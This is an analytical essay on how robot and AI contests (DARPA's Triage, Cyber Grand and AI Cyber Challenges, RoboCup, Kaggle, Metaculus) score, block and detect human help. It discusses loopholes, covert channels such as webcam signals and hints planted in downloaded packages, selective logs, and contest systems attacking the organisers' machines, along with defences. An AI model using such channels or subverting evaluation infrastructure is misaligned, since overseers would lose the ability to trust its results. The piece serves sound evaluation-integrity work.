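| Safety officer | May stop a robot on the course, which then stays out of the run | May stop a robot, which the supervisor may restart; may land a dangerous drone, which must then leave |
| Data withheld from the crew | What robots sense on the course | What software concludes from the sensor data |

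Neither contest allows the people beside the course to use the internet or make phone calls during a run, whereas in 2015 DARPA invited teams to bring in help from elsewhere. The Triage Challenge also bars people from talking to casualties through a robot's loudspeaker. To help assess how alert an actor is, a robot may ask him to open his eyes, but the request must come from its software.

### When the pilot finds the casualty

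The boundary between triage and navigation is hardest to maintain when a person controls the camera. For example, a pilot flying a drone over rubble might notice a hand between two slabs on the live video, bring the drone down and keep the camera on the hand. The software then detects a person, finds signs of heavy bleeding and sends a report marked "urgent". Nobody has edited the report or told the software about the injury.

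The software made the diagnosis itself, but the pilot searched the rubble, recognised a small patch of skin as a person and chose an angle that showed the wound. These are all acts of perception, so the pilot supplied information as well as steering through the joystick. Drawing a box around the hand with a mouse would have given the software much the same hint, that this part of the scene was worth examining.

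DARPA treats the two acts differently. In the August rules it lists examples of forbidden help:

- marking regions of interest;
- taking photographs;
- marking casualties on an image;
- confirming or rejecting a category or injury that the software proposes.

DARPA's rule classes positioning the sensors as navigation, which people may do. A pilot may therefore point the camera so that a casualty fills the frame, but may not press the shutter. The rule bars people from making or correcting a diagnosis but lets them decide where the software should look, even though DARPA lists locating people among the tasks that software must do alone.

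A stricter rule would be hard to apply. A pilot has to choose where to point the camera, and a judge cannot tell whether the pilot lowered a drone after seeing a hand or to avoid a cable. Banning piloting altogether would shut out teams with good medical software but poor robots, and DARPA says its priority is software that recognises signs of injury, not new vehicles.

DARPA designs its tests to reduce the problem. In the tests of diagnosis and vital signs, it gives every team a list of the casualties' locations before the run, so a pilot can help only by choosing a good view, not by spotting casualties. In the test of finding casualties, where a pilot's eyesight would help most, a team can win the prize only if its robots navigate autonomously for at least 60 per cent of the time. A person could still do the searching for up to six minutes of a 15-minute run.

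People have the most control over the view in an option for teams without a robot. In the diagnosis and vital-signs tests, these teams may have a person carry a pack of sensors through the course, accompanied by a DARPA escort and staying at least two metres from each casualty. The software still makes every assessment, so a high score is good evidence that it can recognise injuries from views a person has chosen, but it may not do as well with views chosen by a robot. An organiser could test this by giving the same software recordings of the same casualties from a human carrier and from a robot navigating alone. If it assessed 16 of 20 casualties correctly from the carrier's recordings and only 10 from the robot's, the difference of six would be a rough measure of how much the person's choice of view had helped.

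## How contests score human help

Organisers who allow human help, or expect it to happen anyway, have to decide how it affects the result. Most use one or more of four methods. Under a ban, a result does not count if anyone intervenes. A fixed penalty takes off the same number of points or minutes for each intervention. A coefficient multiplies the score or time by a number that depends on how people controlled the robot. Under an autonomy threshold, a result counts only if at least a set share of the run passes without human control.

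Suppose two robots each finish a course in 20 minutes. A person corrects Robot A three times, for five seconds each time, and steers Robot B once, for six minutes.

| Device | Robot A (15 seconds of help) | Robot B (6 minutes of help) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Does not count | Does not count |
| Penalty of 2 minutes per intervention | 26 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Coefficient of 1.2 for any human control | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
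| Threshold of 80 per cent | 20 minutes | Does not count |

Robot A needed far less help, but the fixed penalty puts Robot B ahead because the penalty depends on the number of interventions, not their length. A team facing such a penalty does best to intervene rarely and, when it does, to keep control for as long as that helps. Under the coefficient, a single correction lowers the score as much as steering throughout, so a team that has made one has no reason to stop intervening. Under the threshold, Robot A scores as though nobody had helped it, so a team can use up its allowance without losing points.

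### The Beijing half marathon

On 19 April 2026, more than 100 teams entered humanoid robots in a half marathon in Beijing. Some robots navigated by themselves, and operators controlled others remotely. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), the organisers ranked both groups together but multiplied the remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2. A judge in a golf cart accompanied each robot and recorded rule violations, battery swaps and penalty time.

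A remote-controlled robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese company Honor, crossed the finish line first in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. Multiplying its time by 1.2 raised it to about 57:59. Another Honor robot, which navigated autonomously, won the title with a time of 50:26.

To tie with the winner, the remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42:02 (50:26 ÷ 1.2), more than six minutes faster than it did. That means averaging about 30 kilometres per hour instead of 26. A smaller coefficient would have given the same winner, as long as it was above about 1.044, the ratio of the two times (50:26 ÷ 48:19).

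If 1.2 measures anything, it should be the ratio of the time a robot takes alone to the time the same robot takes with an operator. The two Honor robots give a rough estimate of 1.044 for that ratio, much closer to 1 than to 1.2. This evidence is weak because it rests on one run by each robot, and Honor may have tuned them differently. The remote-controlled robot also set off first, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), so it had nobody to overtake. A proper measurement would need several robots to run the course several times each with and without an operator. Even then, the result would apply only to similar courses, because a robot that loses little time finding its way along a road might lose a lot in a cluttered building.

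The organisers presented the coefficient as an incentive. When they announced the race, they said they would encourage more robots to compete autonomously by adjusting the results of teams that used "non-autonomous assistance" (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025). An incentive may reasonably be larger than the advantage it offsets, because teams have to decide months ahead whether to pay for navigation software, and an autonomous robot might wander off the course and not finish. CGTN reported that about 40 per cent of the teams chose autonomy, but that figure alone cannot show how many would have done so without the coefficient.

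A coefficient adds more minutes to a slow robot's time than to a fast one's. It added 9 minutes and 40 seconds for the robot that finished first. A remote-controlled robot that matched the 2025 winning time of 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds would have had about 32 minutes added.

Adjusted times also cause confusion outside the contest. CGTN gives the human world record for the half marathon as 57:20. The remote-controlled robot finished about nine minutes faster than that, but its adjusted time is 39 seconds slower than the record. The raw time shows how fast the machine ran, and the adjusted time is useful only for ranking it against the others, so a results list needs both times and the type of control.

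### From a surcharge to a ban

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August, 23 of the 30 sporting events reportedly required full autonomy, so in most events teams could no longer use remote control and accept a worse time.

A ban makes the result easier to interpret because no times are multiplied, but it shrinks the field. At the April race, a ban would have excluded about 60 per cent of the teams, and the organisers would have learned nothing about how fast those robots could run. A coefficient makes sense while few teams can manage without an operator, and a ban becomes practical once enough of them can. In running, at least, the April result suggested that this point was near, because the best autonomous robot was only about two minutes behind the best remote-controlled one before any adjustment.

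Organisers can also apply a ban on human help to small parts of a run. RoboCup is an international series of robot competitions, and in its Rescue Robot League, robots cross lanes filled with gravel, ramps, steps and other obstacles. Under the rules in the league's *2026 Championship, Icheon, South Korea* (2026), a full crossing of a lane earns 1 point if an operator drives the robot and 15 if the operator's hands stay off the controls throughout. The operator may take over at any time to finish the crossing, but the whole crossing then counts as teleoperated.

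The difference is large enough to change how teams should spend their time. A trial allows ten minutes for up to ten crossings, so one autonomous crossing, at 15 points, is worth more than ten driven by hand, at 1 point each. Suppose a robot succeeds alone with probability *p*, and the operator always finishes the crossing when it fails. Each attempt then earns 15*p* + (1 − *p*) points on average. At a success rate of one in five, the average is 3.8 points, so the team gains by trying autonomy even if each attempt takes over three times as long as driving by hand. A failed attempt loses the team only time, which suits the league's stated aim of pushing teams to improve their methods.

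The league also gives an award for autonomous mobility, which requires at least six successful autonomous crossings in the later rounds. Failed attempts do not affect eligibility, so a robot that succeeded in six out of twenty attempts would qualify, as would one that succeeded in six out of six, although a rescue crew would regard the two very differently.

A robot can still earn the 15 points if operators control it in the zones at both ends of the lane, for example to set waypoints or create maps. A person could therefore watch the robot fail, correct its route in the end zone and send it off again. A successful crossing is good evidence that the robot can follow a plan over rough ground without help, but weaker evidence that it worked out the plan itself.

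### Paying for part of a task

The all-or-nothing rule for crossings is simple, but it gives no credit for the half that the robot did alone. The RoboCup Rescue Robot League splits robot-arm tasks into two parts, driving to the object and using the arm. It multiplies the points by 10 if an operator drives the robot there and the arm then does the task by itself, and by 20 if the robot does both parts by itself. An inspection worth 2 points under full human control is worth 20 or 40 under these rules. A team with a good arm controller and poor navigation can therefore earn extra points for the arm and still has a reason to improve its navigation.

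In the maze, where robots draw maps and identify objects, the multiplier for full autonomy is only 5. Operators who work over a deliberately degraded radio link get a multiplier of 2. Depending on the task, the league values autonomy at 5, 10, 15 or 20 times human control. These round numbers more likely reflect what the league wants to encourage than measurements of difficulty, though autonomy may be harder in some tasks than others.

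The files that teams submit from the maze are more informative than the multipliers. For each object, the team must record the time, which robot found it and whether that robot was in autonomous or teleoperated mode. A file could show, for example, that a robot found eight objects alone and two under human control, whereas the score would show only that the run did not qualify for the multiplier of 5.

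RoboCup@Home, a related contest for household robots, lets teams use human help for a single step. Under a rule that the organisers call "Deus ex Machina", a robot that cannot open a door may ask a person to open it. The team gives up points for that step but can still earn points for what follows. If help were banned, the run would end at the door, and the judges could not assess the robot's other skills.

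### Penalties, resets and restarts

At the 2015 Robotics Challenge finals, the penalty for physically rescuing a robot was ten minutes. A single rescue would have raised Team KAIST's winning time to 54:28, putting it behind IHMC's 50:26. The penalty was the same whether rescuers lifted a robot that had fallen flat or only freed its foot.

RoboCup Rescue penalises physical help with lost time. If anyone touches the robot during a trial, the team must take a reset of at least two minutes, while people carry the robot back to the previous end zone. A robot that makes one crossing a minute loses two crossings during a two-minute reset. Those crossings are worth 2 points if an operator is driving and 30 if the robot is working alone, so the penalty is heaviest for the robots that otherwise need the least help.

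Resets may also let a team pass information to the operator, who has to work from the robot's own sensor data, without watching the robot, and may not communicate with teammates "unless reset". Teammates beside the lane might see that a leg is caught on a rail, which the operator cannot see on the screen. The operator could declare a reset, ask what went wrong and continue knowing more about the obstacle, though the team would lose two minutes. No team is known to have used resets this way. Organisers could prevent it by letting teammates discuss repairs during a reset but not the course, much as DARPA restricted radio conversations in the Triage Challenge.

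In a student contest at Minnesota State University, Mankato, teams lose 3 points for a human intervention in a machine that works through a series of steps. Two rules leave some human help out of the score. Any number of interventions during a single step count as one, and if the team calls a restart, earlier interventions do not count.

Under the first rule, a team loses points only for the first intervention in each step. If a student has to release a jammed ball, the team loses 3 points, but the student can then straighten the ramp and push the next lever without further penalty. The official record would show one intervention even if the student had carried out almost the entire step by hand. The rule does spare judges from arguing about whether two quick touches were one intervention or two. Limiting the time or the number of touches within each step would keep most of that advantage.

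The second rule lets a team discard a bad start. Suppose a machine has five steps, and each needs human help one time in five, independently of the others. The chance of a run without help is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If the team may restart twice, and does so whenever someone has to touch the machine, its chance of getting a run without help rises to 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent, although the machine itself has not improved.

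Nobody is known to have exploited either rule, and doing so in a student contest would cause little harm. Organisers could allow restarts after genuine faults but carry earlier penalties over to the new run, or at least publish the number of restarts next to the score.

### The Triage Challenge's clock

For the Triage Challenge, DARPA needed to measure the share of a run in which people steered the robots. A judge cannot easily tell which keystrokes matter, so DARPA based the measurement on events that a judge can see. Under the January 2026 rules, teleoperation time began when someone picked up a control stick or stepped into a "no-go zone" around the base station, and each instance added at least 15 seconds. A team's robots had to navigate autonomously for 80 per cent of the time to win the prize for finding casualties or to qualify for the final rounds with medics.

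In a 20-minute run, that left 20 per cent, or 240 seconds, for human control. If each brief touch counted as 15 seconds, a team could make at most 16. But the wording, "a minimum of 15 seconds will added", can be read two ways. The 15 seconds could be a floor, so that a five-second touch counts as 15 seconds, or a surcharge added to the actual time, so that it counts as 20.

| Length of each touch | Touches allowed if 15 seconds is a floor | Touches allowed if 15 seconds is a surcharge |
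|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 16 | 15 |
| 5 seconds | 16 | 12 |
| 15 seconds | 16 | 8 |
| 60 seconds | 4 | 3 |

The two readings also encourage different behaviour. With a floor, an operator who has used the stick for one second can use it for another 14 without using up more of the allowance, whereas a surcharge gives the operator a reason to put the stick down because each additional second is still deducted. Under either reading, a few long interventions use up less of the allowance than many short ones with the same total length.

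DARPA relaxed both numbers before the final in November. The version it issued on 2 June still had the 80 per cent threshold and the 15-second minimum, but by 1 August DARPA had lowered them to 60 per cent and one second. In a 20-minute run, this doubled the allowance to 480 seconds and raised the greatest possible number of brief touches from 16 to 480. The ambiguity now matters much less, since a five-second touch would count as either five or six seconds.

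Perhaps too few teams could reach 80 per cent. The 15-second minimum may also have discouraged operators from acting on safety problems, and they should not have to weigh a prize against the risk of a drone hitting an actor. DARPA required teams to correct robots that moved erratically or left the course, and in a 15-minute run each correction would have used at least a twelfth of the allowance.

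The August rules also defined more precisely what starts the clock. Operators in the launch area leave their controllers on a table, and the clock starts when someone touches the table or anything on it. For supervisors, time accumulates while anyone is within four feet (about 1.2 metres) of the base station tables.

This clock measures control only indirectly, by recording where people are. It overstates human help when a supervisor walks up to the screen to check a battery and touches nothing. It can understate human help when a short command has a long effect. In the test of finding casualties, a team may have five robots on the course. With suitable software, a supervisor could step in for a second or two and press one key to send all five to new areas, where they might search for several minutes. Under the January rules, that would have counted as at least 15 seconds. There is no report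 of a team doing this in the final, but it would keep a person's judgement in the search while adding little time to the clock.

A one-second minimum also requires more accurate timing. If a judge is two seconds late in noticing each of 30 entries into the zone, the recorded time is a minute short, or 5 per cent of a 20-minute run. That error could easily change whether a team meets the threshold. The old minimum was crude, but small timing errors did not matter for brief touches.

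### What a threshold is worth

In the rounds where medics work alongside the robots, DARPA also used autonomy to adjust the score. In January it planned a bonus of unspecified size for every minute of autonomy, which would have rewarded every reduction in human control. The final rules instead give 15 points to any team that reaches 60 per cent autonomy. A team therefore gains 15 points by going from 59 per cent to 60, but no further bonus by going from 60 to 90.

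The bonus is large compared with the rest of the score. Teams earn up to 20 points for medics treating severely injured casualties in time, so the bonus is worth as much as treating three-quarters of them. If eight casualties will die during the run unless a medic reaches them, each one treated is worth 2.5 points. A rescue service whose robots were stuck would take the controls to save even one person, but a team that has used up its allowance would have to save six more people to make up for the lost bonus on this measure alone. Finding and classifying casualties faster would earn further points, so the break-even number could be lower.

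Teams could also choose when to use their allowance. Under DARPA's final rules, medics enter ten minutes after the start, exactly 40 per cent of the way through a 25-minute run. A team could therefore steer its robots by hand until the medics arrive, while the robots are searching an unknown area. It could then let the robots work alone and still receive the full bonus for autonomy. No team is known to have done this. DARPA could prevent it by applying the threshold to each phase of the run separately.

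Violante (2026) reported in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won the Triage Challenge and its $1.5 million prize. To compete for that prize under the final rules, a team's robots had to navigate autonomously for at least 60 per cent of each run in the first three single-skill tests. The win therefore implies that RoboScout met this standard, but does not show whether it would have met the 80 per cent that DARPA required until the summer. DARPA could show this by publishing the teleoperation time for each run, which its judges had to measure.

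## Keeping out and detecting undeclared help

To prevent or detect undeclared help, organisers can remove the channels people could use to control a system before a run starts, or leave some open and monitor them. Removal is usually more reliable because nobody has to recognise the help when it happens. But organisers have to find every channel first, and some systems cannot work without an outside connection.

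### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA relied on keeping human help out at the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven teams had each built a computer system to compete in a hacking contest on its own. The systems received unfamiliar programs with security flaws. They had to find the flaws, patch their own copies, and attack their opponents' copies by writing exploits, which are inputs that trigger a flaw. First prize was $2 million, and a skilled hacker could have helped a system by sending it a few lines of text.

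DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) banned human help with any of this reasoning and threatened offenders with disqualification. DARPA kept its methods of detecting cheating secret, because teams might defeat methods they knew about. It was open about the physical isolation, which DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016) sets out in advance:

1. On the day before the final, DARPA would end the teams' remote access to their machines and withdraw the cables that had provided it.
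2. Staff would then certify the air gap, a physical separation between the machines and every outside network. DARPA's *CFE Event Plan* required them to remove all wireless devices from inside it.
3. During the contest, only the referees and the programme manager could cross the gap, in full view of the teams.
4. The machines might receive several contests after disconnection, only one of which would count, and DARPA would not notify them when it began.
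5. Data about the game would leave through a one-way link that spectators could see.
6. Everyone who had built, run or refereed the contest would sign a document certifying that the machines had worked autonomously. DARPA invited competitors to sign it too.

The one-way link was a robot that changed Blu-ray discs. Commentators needed data from the game, but a network cable carrying data out might also have carried commands in. DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016), the referees' timed record of their actions, shows that staff loaded numbered discs into the robot and tested it before the start. The backup robot had failed that morning.

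DARPA also told the electricians to leave every cable visible, so that spectators could see there were no hidden inputs. One electrician said in DARPA's *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style, August 4th, noon PDT* that his company normally hid its cables and that this arrangement looked ugly.

The referees also exported one round's data on a USB drive for the team making the graphics, although Communications of the ACM described the disc robot as the only data link to the outside. They noted the name of the cadet "who caught the USB drive". This data also went out, so it could not have helped a competitor. A USB drive carrying data in would have been a serious breach, and the two are easy to confuse unless someone records each transfer.

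About a day after the contest ended, staff discovered that someone had broken the air gap within the previous 70 minutes. A power box stood just inside the glass wall, with cables running out between two panels to audio-visual equipment. This was too late to affect the contest, but it shows that staff have to keep checking an air gap after certifying it, because even electricians with no stake in the result can break it.

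### A request to reboot

The most serious challenge to the machines' autonomy was a request made openly to the referees. In mid-afternoon, the company ForAllSecure saw from the published game data that its system, Mayhem, seemed to have stopped sending exploits, and it asked for a full reboot if this was true.

The referees first checked whether their own equipment was at fault. They found that Mayhem was still sending exploits, but for programs no longer in play, including one that had left the contest in round 51, when the game had reached round 68. The referees paused the game for about 20 minutes and compared ForAllSecure's settings with those of a team whose exploits were getting through. Later they tested ForAllSecure's connection by sending a deliberately invalid exploit through it. The connection recognised the current programs, so the fault was in Mayhem.

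DARPA's programme manager decided to allow the reboot, recorded in the log as "human input into the autonomous system", only if every team agreed. The teams voted it down. Mayhem won anyway, with 270,042 points to the runner-up's 262,036, a margin of about 3 per cent. The referees saw Mayhem upload valid patched programs in round 86 and an exploit in round 95, so *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), an analysis of the published data, slightly exaggerates when it says that Mayhem did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds.

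Rebooting Mayhem would not have given it information about any program's flaws, but it would have been an intervention, because a person would have noticed the fault and chosen the remedy. The request could reach the machines only through the referees, the one control channel that DARPA could not remove. DARPA had planned for broken hardware by letting teams hand in sealed discs with installation instructions, which referees would use to try to reinstall the system without the team's help. Four of the seven teams handed in discs.

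Machines inside an air gap can still cheat by attacking the contest's own computers. Team Shellphish (2017), which placed third, reports in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that systems had to submit their attacks and patches through DARPA's interface instead of attacking opponents or installing patches directly. Thompson and Vidas (2018) describe a system they built to vet the submitted software for attempts to subvert the contest. They wanted to assure the government and the other competitors that the winners had earned their prizes.

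Afterwards DARPA released all the code that the machines had produced. Outsiders could test whether a patch fixed a flaw, but they needed the machine's own source code to see how it had arrived at the patch. In January 2017 Team Shellphish believed it was the only team to have published its machine's source code.

### Systems that need outside services

An air gap was no longer practical in DARPA's successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, because the finalists' systems used large language models, most of which ran on commercial providers' computers. The scored round opened on 26 June 2025, and DARPA announced the winners in August. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the seven systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours, searching for and repairing flaws in 53 software projects.

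DARPA therefore kept the teams out while leaving a few connections open. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) addresses several ways in which a person could have reached a system:

| Possible way in | DARPA's measure |
|---|---|
| The team logs in to its own cloud account | DARPA revoked the team's access when the round opened |
| The system contacts a computer that the team controls | DARPA limited internet access to its own interface, approved model services and resources for building the software under test |
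| A person answers questions in place of a model | Systems could use only approved commercial models, with access keys from DARPA, or models running inside the team's competition cloud account |
| A team's own model contains prepared answers | DARPA had to approve the model a week before and be able to rebuild it from its training data |

The third measure matters because it is hard to tell who answers a question that a system sends over the internet. If a team could choose any address for its "model", an expert could sit at the other end and type the replies. With a commercial service and DARPA's own keys, a team would need an accomplice at the provider to do this.

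The resources for building software were probably the weakest point. Programmers often use packages downloaded from public collections, some of which accept additions from anyone. A team could, in principle, publish a package halfway through the round with a hint in its description, and its system could read the hint during an ordinary download. There is no report that anyone did this. DARPA could make it harder by freezing the permitted packages before the round, which would keep out anything written later.

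DARPA also required each system to record its use of language models, including the prompts and responses. It used these records to check each team's spending on model services against a $50,000 limit. Because the systems produced the records, one could have been built to leave something out. But the providers would have their own records of the use of DARPA's keys, and comparing the two would reveal any call missing from a system's records.

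Nobody could fix a fault during the competition. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that a single failure could stop a system for good. In *Two-year Recap* (2025), lkmidas, a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, recalls preparing for a final of up to ten days. Errors in building the software had stopped the team's system from working at all on some semi-final tasks. For the final, the team chose simple and stable methods over new ones, so the ban on help influenced the system's design as well as its result.

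All seven finalists agreed to publish their systems, whereas only one was known to have done so after the 2016 contest. Zhang and colleagues studied records from the contest and had at least two security experts examine each system's code. They wanted to understand the techniques, not to look for cheating, but others could use the same material to look for it. However, rerunning a system exactly may become impossible because commercial providers change and withdraw their models.

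### Running submitted code offline

When a system is only software and needs no outside service, organisers can run it themselves and give its makers no access during the run. DARPA did this in the virtual part of the Subterranean Challenge. Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, does it routinely for the AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize, a mathematics contest, and for ARC Prize, which uses visual puzzles. Teams upload their code, and Kaggle runs it without internet access on problems the teams have not seen.

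A person has almost no way to help during such a run, but can still learn something between runs. Suppose a contest has 50 hidden problems and a team may submit once a day and see its score. There are 51 possible scores, so each one can carry up to log₂ 51, or about 5.7, bits. To check a guess at one answer, the team could submit a program that gives that answer and gets every other problem wrong. A score of 1 would confirm the guess. Kaggle limits the value of such tricks by using a second set of hidden problems for the final ranking and withholding those scores until the contest ends.

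Running a system offline also doesn't show how much of its skill came from people. In Kaggle's first contest with the ARC puzzles, in 2020, the winner solved many of the published puzzles and then wrote more than a hundred picture transformations by hand. The program searched for combinations of these that worked on new puzzles. This was legitimate, and nobody helped during the run, but the score reflects the programmer's insight more than a similar score would from a system that had learned the transformations itself.

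Leading commercial models cannot enter this kind of contest because their owners do not hand them over. ARC Prize tests them separately through the providers' services, using a different set of hidden puzzles. These puzzles are less secret than the ones that never leave Kaggle, because ARC Prize has to send them to another company's computers.

### Watching radios, screens and networks

Organisers cannot remove a communication channel that the contest needs. In the Subterranean Challenge, the supervisor needed radio to command the robots, so DARPA had to keep others from using it. DARPA monitored the spectrum while teams waited to compete. During a run, the rest of the crew could connect to robots only by cable and only in the staging area, though safety officers were allowed limited use of radio.

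These restrictions made monitoring easier. A forbidden transmitter is hard to pick out among permitted wireless keyboards, headsets and tablets, but when almost everyone must use cables, any unexpected signal is worth investigating. A radio receiver still cannot show who is at the keyboard, and a supervisor's command looks the same whether or not a colleague suggested it.

DARPA planned to have staff and cameras observe people in the staging area, and to record the supervisor's screens through devices attached to the video cables. Recording from the cable is better than pointing a camera at the screen because nobody can block the view. A recording could show, for example, that a supervisor drew a route by hand. It would not necessarily show a keyboard shortcut that changed nothing on the screen, so a judge would also need a record of the commands the robots received. DARPA expected to use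 the footage in its live broadcast and did not mention using it to look for cheating.

RoboCup's soccer leagues have a similar problem with networks. Their robots must play without remote control, but teammates need to tell each other where the ball is. In the Standard Platform League, where all teams used the same model of humanoid robot, the organisers in 2022 limited each team to 1,200 messages per game, which the referees' software could count. That is an average of one message per second over two ten-minute halves. At a maximum of 128 bytes per message, a team could send about 154 kilobytes in a game, enough for only seven or eight small photographs.

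Such a limit would make it very hard to steer a robot from another room, because the operator would see almost nothing. It would do much less to stop someone beside the pitch, who can watch the game directly and would need to send only a few bytes to tell a robot to go left. To catch that person, organisers have to know which device sent each message as well as how many messages there were. They also have to consider signals that do not use the network. Robots in this league have had to recognise a referee's arm signals with their cameras, so they could also recognise arm signals from a coach.

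### A webcam as a control channel

In the 2014 FIRST Robotics Competition, high-school students showed how easily a camera can carry commands. Robots had to act by themselves for the first ten seconds of each match. One of two goals lit up, and a ball scored in it earned five extra points. A robot could look for the lit goal with its own camera, but this was hard to do reliably.

Team 254, a Californian team known as the Cheesy Poofs, published a program called CheesyVision that let a driver signal to the robot without touching a joystick or a key. The driver looked to see which goal was lit, then moved a hand into or out of a marked part of the picture from the webcam on the drivers' station laptop. The program detected the change and sent the result to the robot, which then aimed left or right.

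FIRST's rules allowed this at the time. In 2012 FIRST had even encouraged something similar by letting drivers gesture to robots through a Kinect motion sensor, and it had called the opening part of the match "hybrid" instead of autonomous. In later seasons it barred drivers from interacting with the robot or the control station, directly or indirectly, during the autonomous period, except for safety. The word "indirectly" makes the rule broader than a ban on webcams, because it also covers microphones, light sensors and any other means of signaling the robot.

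The signal carried one bit, left or right. A robot that chose a goal at random would pick the lit one half the time, so the signal added an average of 2.5 points for each ball the robot scored. The driver had done the part of the task that was difficult for the robot, but few people would call this teleoperation under the definitions used for the Triage Challenge or the ALFUS framework, because the robot drove, aimed and threw by itself. A check only for steering or for large amounts of data would miss this kind of help.

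To find such channels, organisers can list everything a system senses during a run and identify which of those things a person can change. For a robot, this includes what its cameras see, what its microphones hear and who walks past it. For a software agent, it includes web pages, emails and shared files. An agent that reads a public web page during a test may receive a hint from anyone who can edit that page.

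### Deep Blue's logs

If organisers neither block nor monitor a channel through which people could help a system, they may have to rely on records to settle a dispute. The best-known case is the May 1997 chess match in New York, in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½.

Kasparov became suspicious after the second game. On its 36th move, Deep Blue could have won material by attacking with its queen. Instead it exchanged pawns, then moved a bishop to a square that left Kasparov few useful moves. Chess computers of the time usually took material when they could, so passing it up looked human to him. He resigned a few moves later. Analysts soon reported that he could have drawn from the final position, which made the machine's play look even stranger. Kasparov suggested that a strong player had intervened, and compared the game to Diego Maradona's "hand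 of God" goal, which the footballer scored with his hand without the referee noticing.

IBM denied that anyone had helped during a game. The rules allowed its team, which worked with grandmasters, to change the program between games. Kasparov asked for the logs of the computer's calculations. IBM refused at the time but later published logs of the games on its website. It also declined a rematch and retired the machine.

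A chess computer's log typically lists the moves it searched, how far ahead it searched and how it scored each position. This can help answer a charge like Kasparov's. For example, if the queen's attack ranked highest at first but its score fell as the search went deeper, the quiet move has an ordinary explanation. If the queen's attack still ranked highest when the search ended, someone would have to explain why the computer played a different move.

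The logs could not prove that nobody had helped, because IBM had created them, kept them and chosen when to release them. A reader could check whether they made sense, but not whether they were complete or unaltered. IBM could have partly solved this by publishing a hash of the log after each game. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and any later change to the file would almost certainly produce a different one. IBM could then have kept the log secret until the match ended, so that Kasparov could not study the machine's analysis, and still have shown that nobody had edited the log after the hash was published.

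In 2016, DARPA's referees similarly recorded a hash of the full Cyber Grand Challenge archive about six hours after the contest ended, and later published signed hashes. This protects the archive from the time the first hash was recorded, but readers have to trust the referees for the six hours before that.

Later chess programs running on ordinary computers have also chosen the disputed bishop move. This weakens the argument that only a human could have found it, but does not show how Deep Blue came to play it in 1997. Kasparov wrote in his book *Deep Thinking* (2017) that he had come to believe there had been no cheating, though he remained critical of IBM's conduct. IBM might have avoided most of the dispute by letting a neutral observer watch the computer and its operators and keep a copy of each log as the game was played.

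### Bots that run on their makers' computers

Evaluators have the least evidence to check when contestants run systems themselves. Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds contests for bots that estimate the probability of future events. Its rules require the bots to forecast with no human in the loop, meaning that no person may supply or approve a forecast. The makers run their own bots, and Metaculus receives only the results. Before it pays prizes, it asks winners for their code or an explanation of how the bot works.

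Suppose a bot gives an event a 70 per cent chance, and its maker thinks this is too low and submits 85. No one could tell from the submitted number that a person had changed it. Someone who read the code could confirm that the bot can forecast alone, but not that it produced this forecast. They also could not tell whether the maker had run the bot five times and selected the answer that seemed most sensible.

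Metaculus could get better evidence by running the leading bots itself on more questions. It could also open some questions without notice and close them soon after. A bot could answer these questions at any hour, but a maker who corrects its forecasts by hand would have to be available for every one. DARPA similarly used unannounced practice sessions before its 2016 final to test whether the machines could play at any time.

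CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025), a hacking contest for AI agents, similarly bans a human in the loop "during execution", but it encourages teams to study the general patterns of the challenges beforehand and adapt their agents to them.

### What each kind of evidence cannot exclude

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Nobody could send commands through the channels that organisers closed | Help before the run, help through the referees, or a channel nobody thought of |
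| Live observation | What people near the system or its controls did | A signal that observers did not recognise, or help from somewhere they were not watching |
| Logs | Which inputs, decisions and outputs the system or the organisers recorded | Events that nobody recorded, or changes made before anyone else had a copy or a hash |
| Code inspection | What the program is able to do without a person | That a different program ran, or that someone changed its output |
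| Repeat runs | Whether the system can get a similar result without its makers | Help in the first run that was small or turned out to be unnecessary |

Organisers can verify which program ran more easily than they can detect a person helping it. They can run the code themselves or, if that isn't possible, may be able to use attestation, a cryptographic statement from the hardware about the program. Neither method would reveal that a person had signalled to the program through a webcam, because the program would be working as its makers intended. An inspector could find the code that reads the webcam, but would have to realise what it was for.

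Repeat runs can detect help even when nobody knows how it was given, provided that it made a large difference. Suppose a system solves 40 of 50 problems in a contest, and the organisers then run it alone on 50 new problems of the same difficulty. If its true success rate is 80 per cent, the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is √(2 × 50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4 problems. A fall from 40 to 25 is almost four times that, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But chance could easily explain a fall from 40 to 36, so a team that had secretly supplied four answers would probably not be caught.

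Repeat runs can also give wrong results. After the 2016 final, DARPA had a separate team check the scores overnight, and its results differed from the referees' for the systems in third and fourth place. Some exploits that had failed every time in the contest worked every time in the check. After the referees recreated the rounds and compared several sets of records, the checking team found that its own software had been testing some of the wrong programs. DARPA (2016) confirmed third place on 7 August, three days after the contest.

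## Counting interventions in self-driving cars

Companies test self-driving cars for years on ordinary roads that they choose themselves, whereas a contest lasts hours or days on a course chosen by its organisers. Regulators have therefore asked companies to count how often people take over. Dividing the distance driven by that count gives an intervention rate. California has the longest public record of such rates. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued testing rules in 2014 and required yearly reports of "disengagements" until it dropped the requirement in 2026.

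The old rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when the car or a person detected a failure of the technology, or when safe operation required the test driver to take manual control immediately. For cars without a driver, the second condition was that safety required the technology to be switched off.

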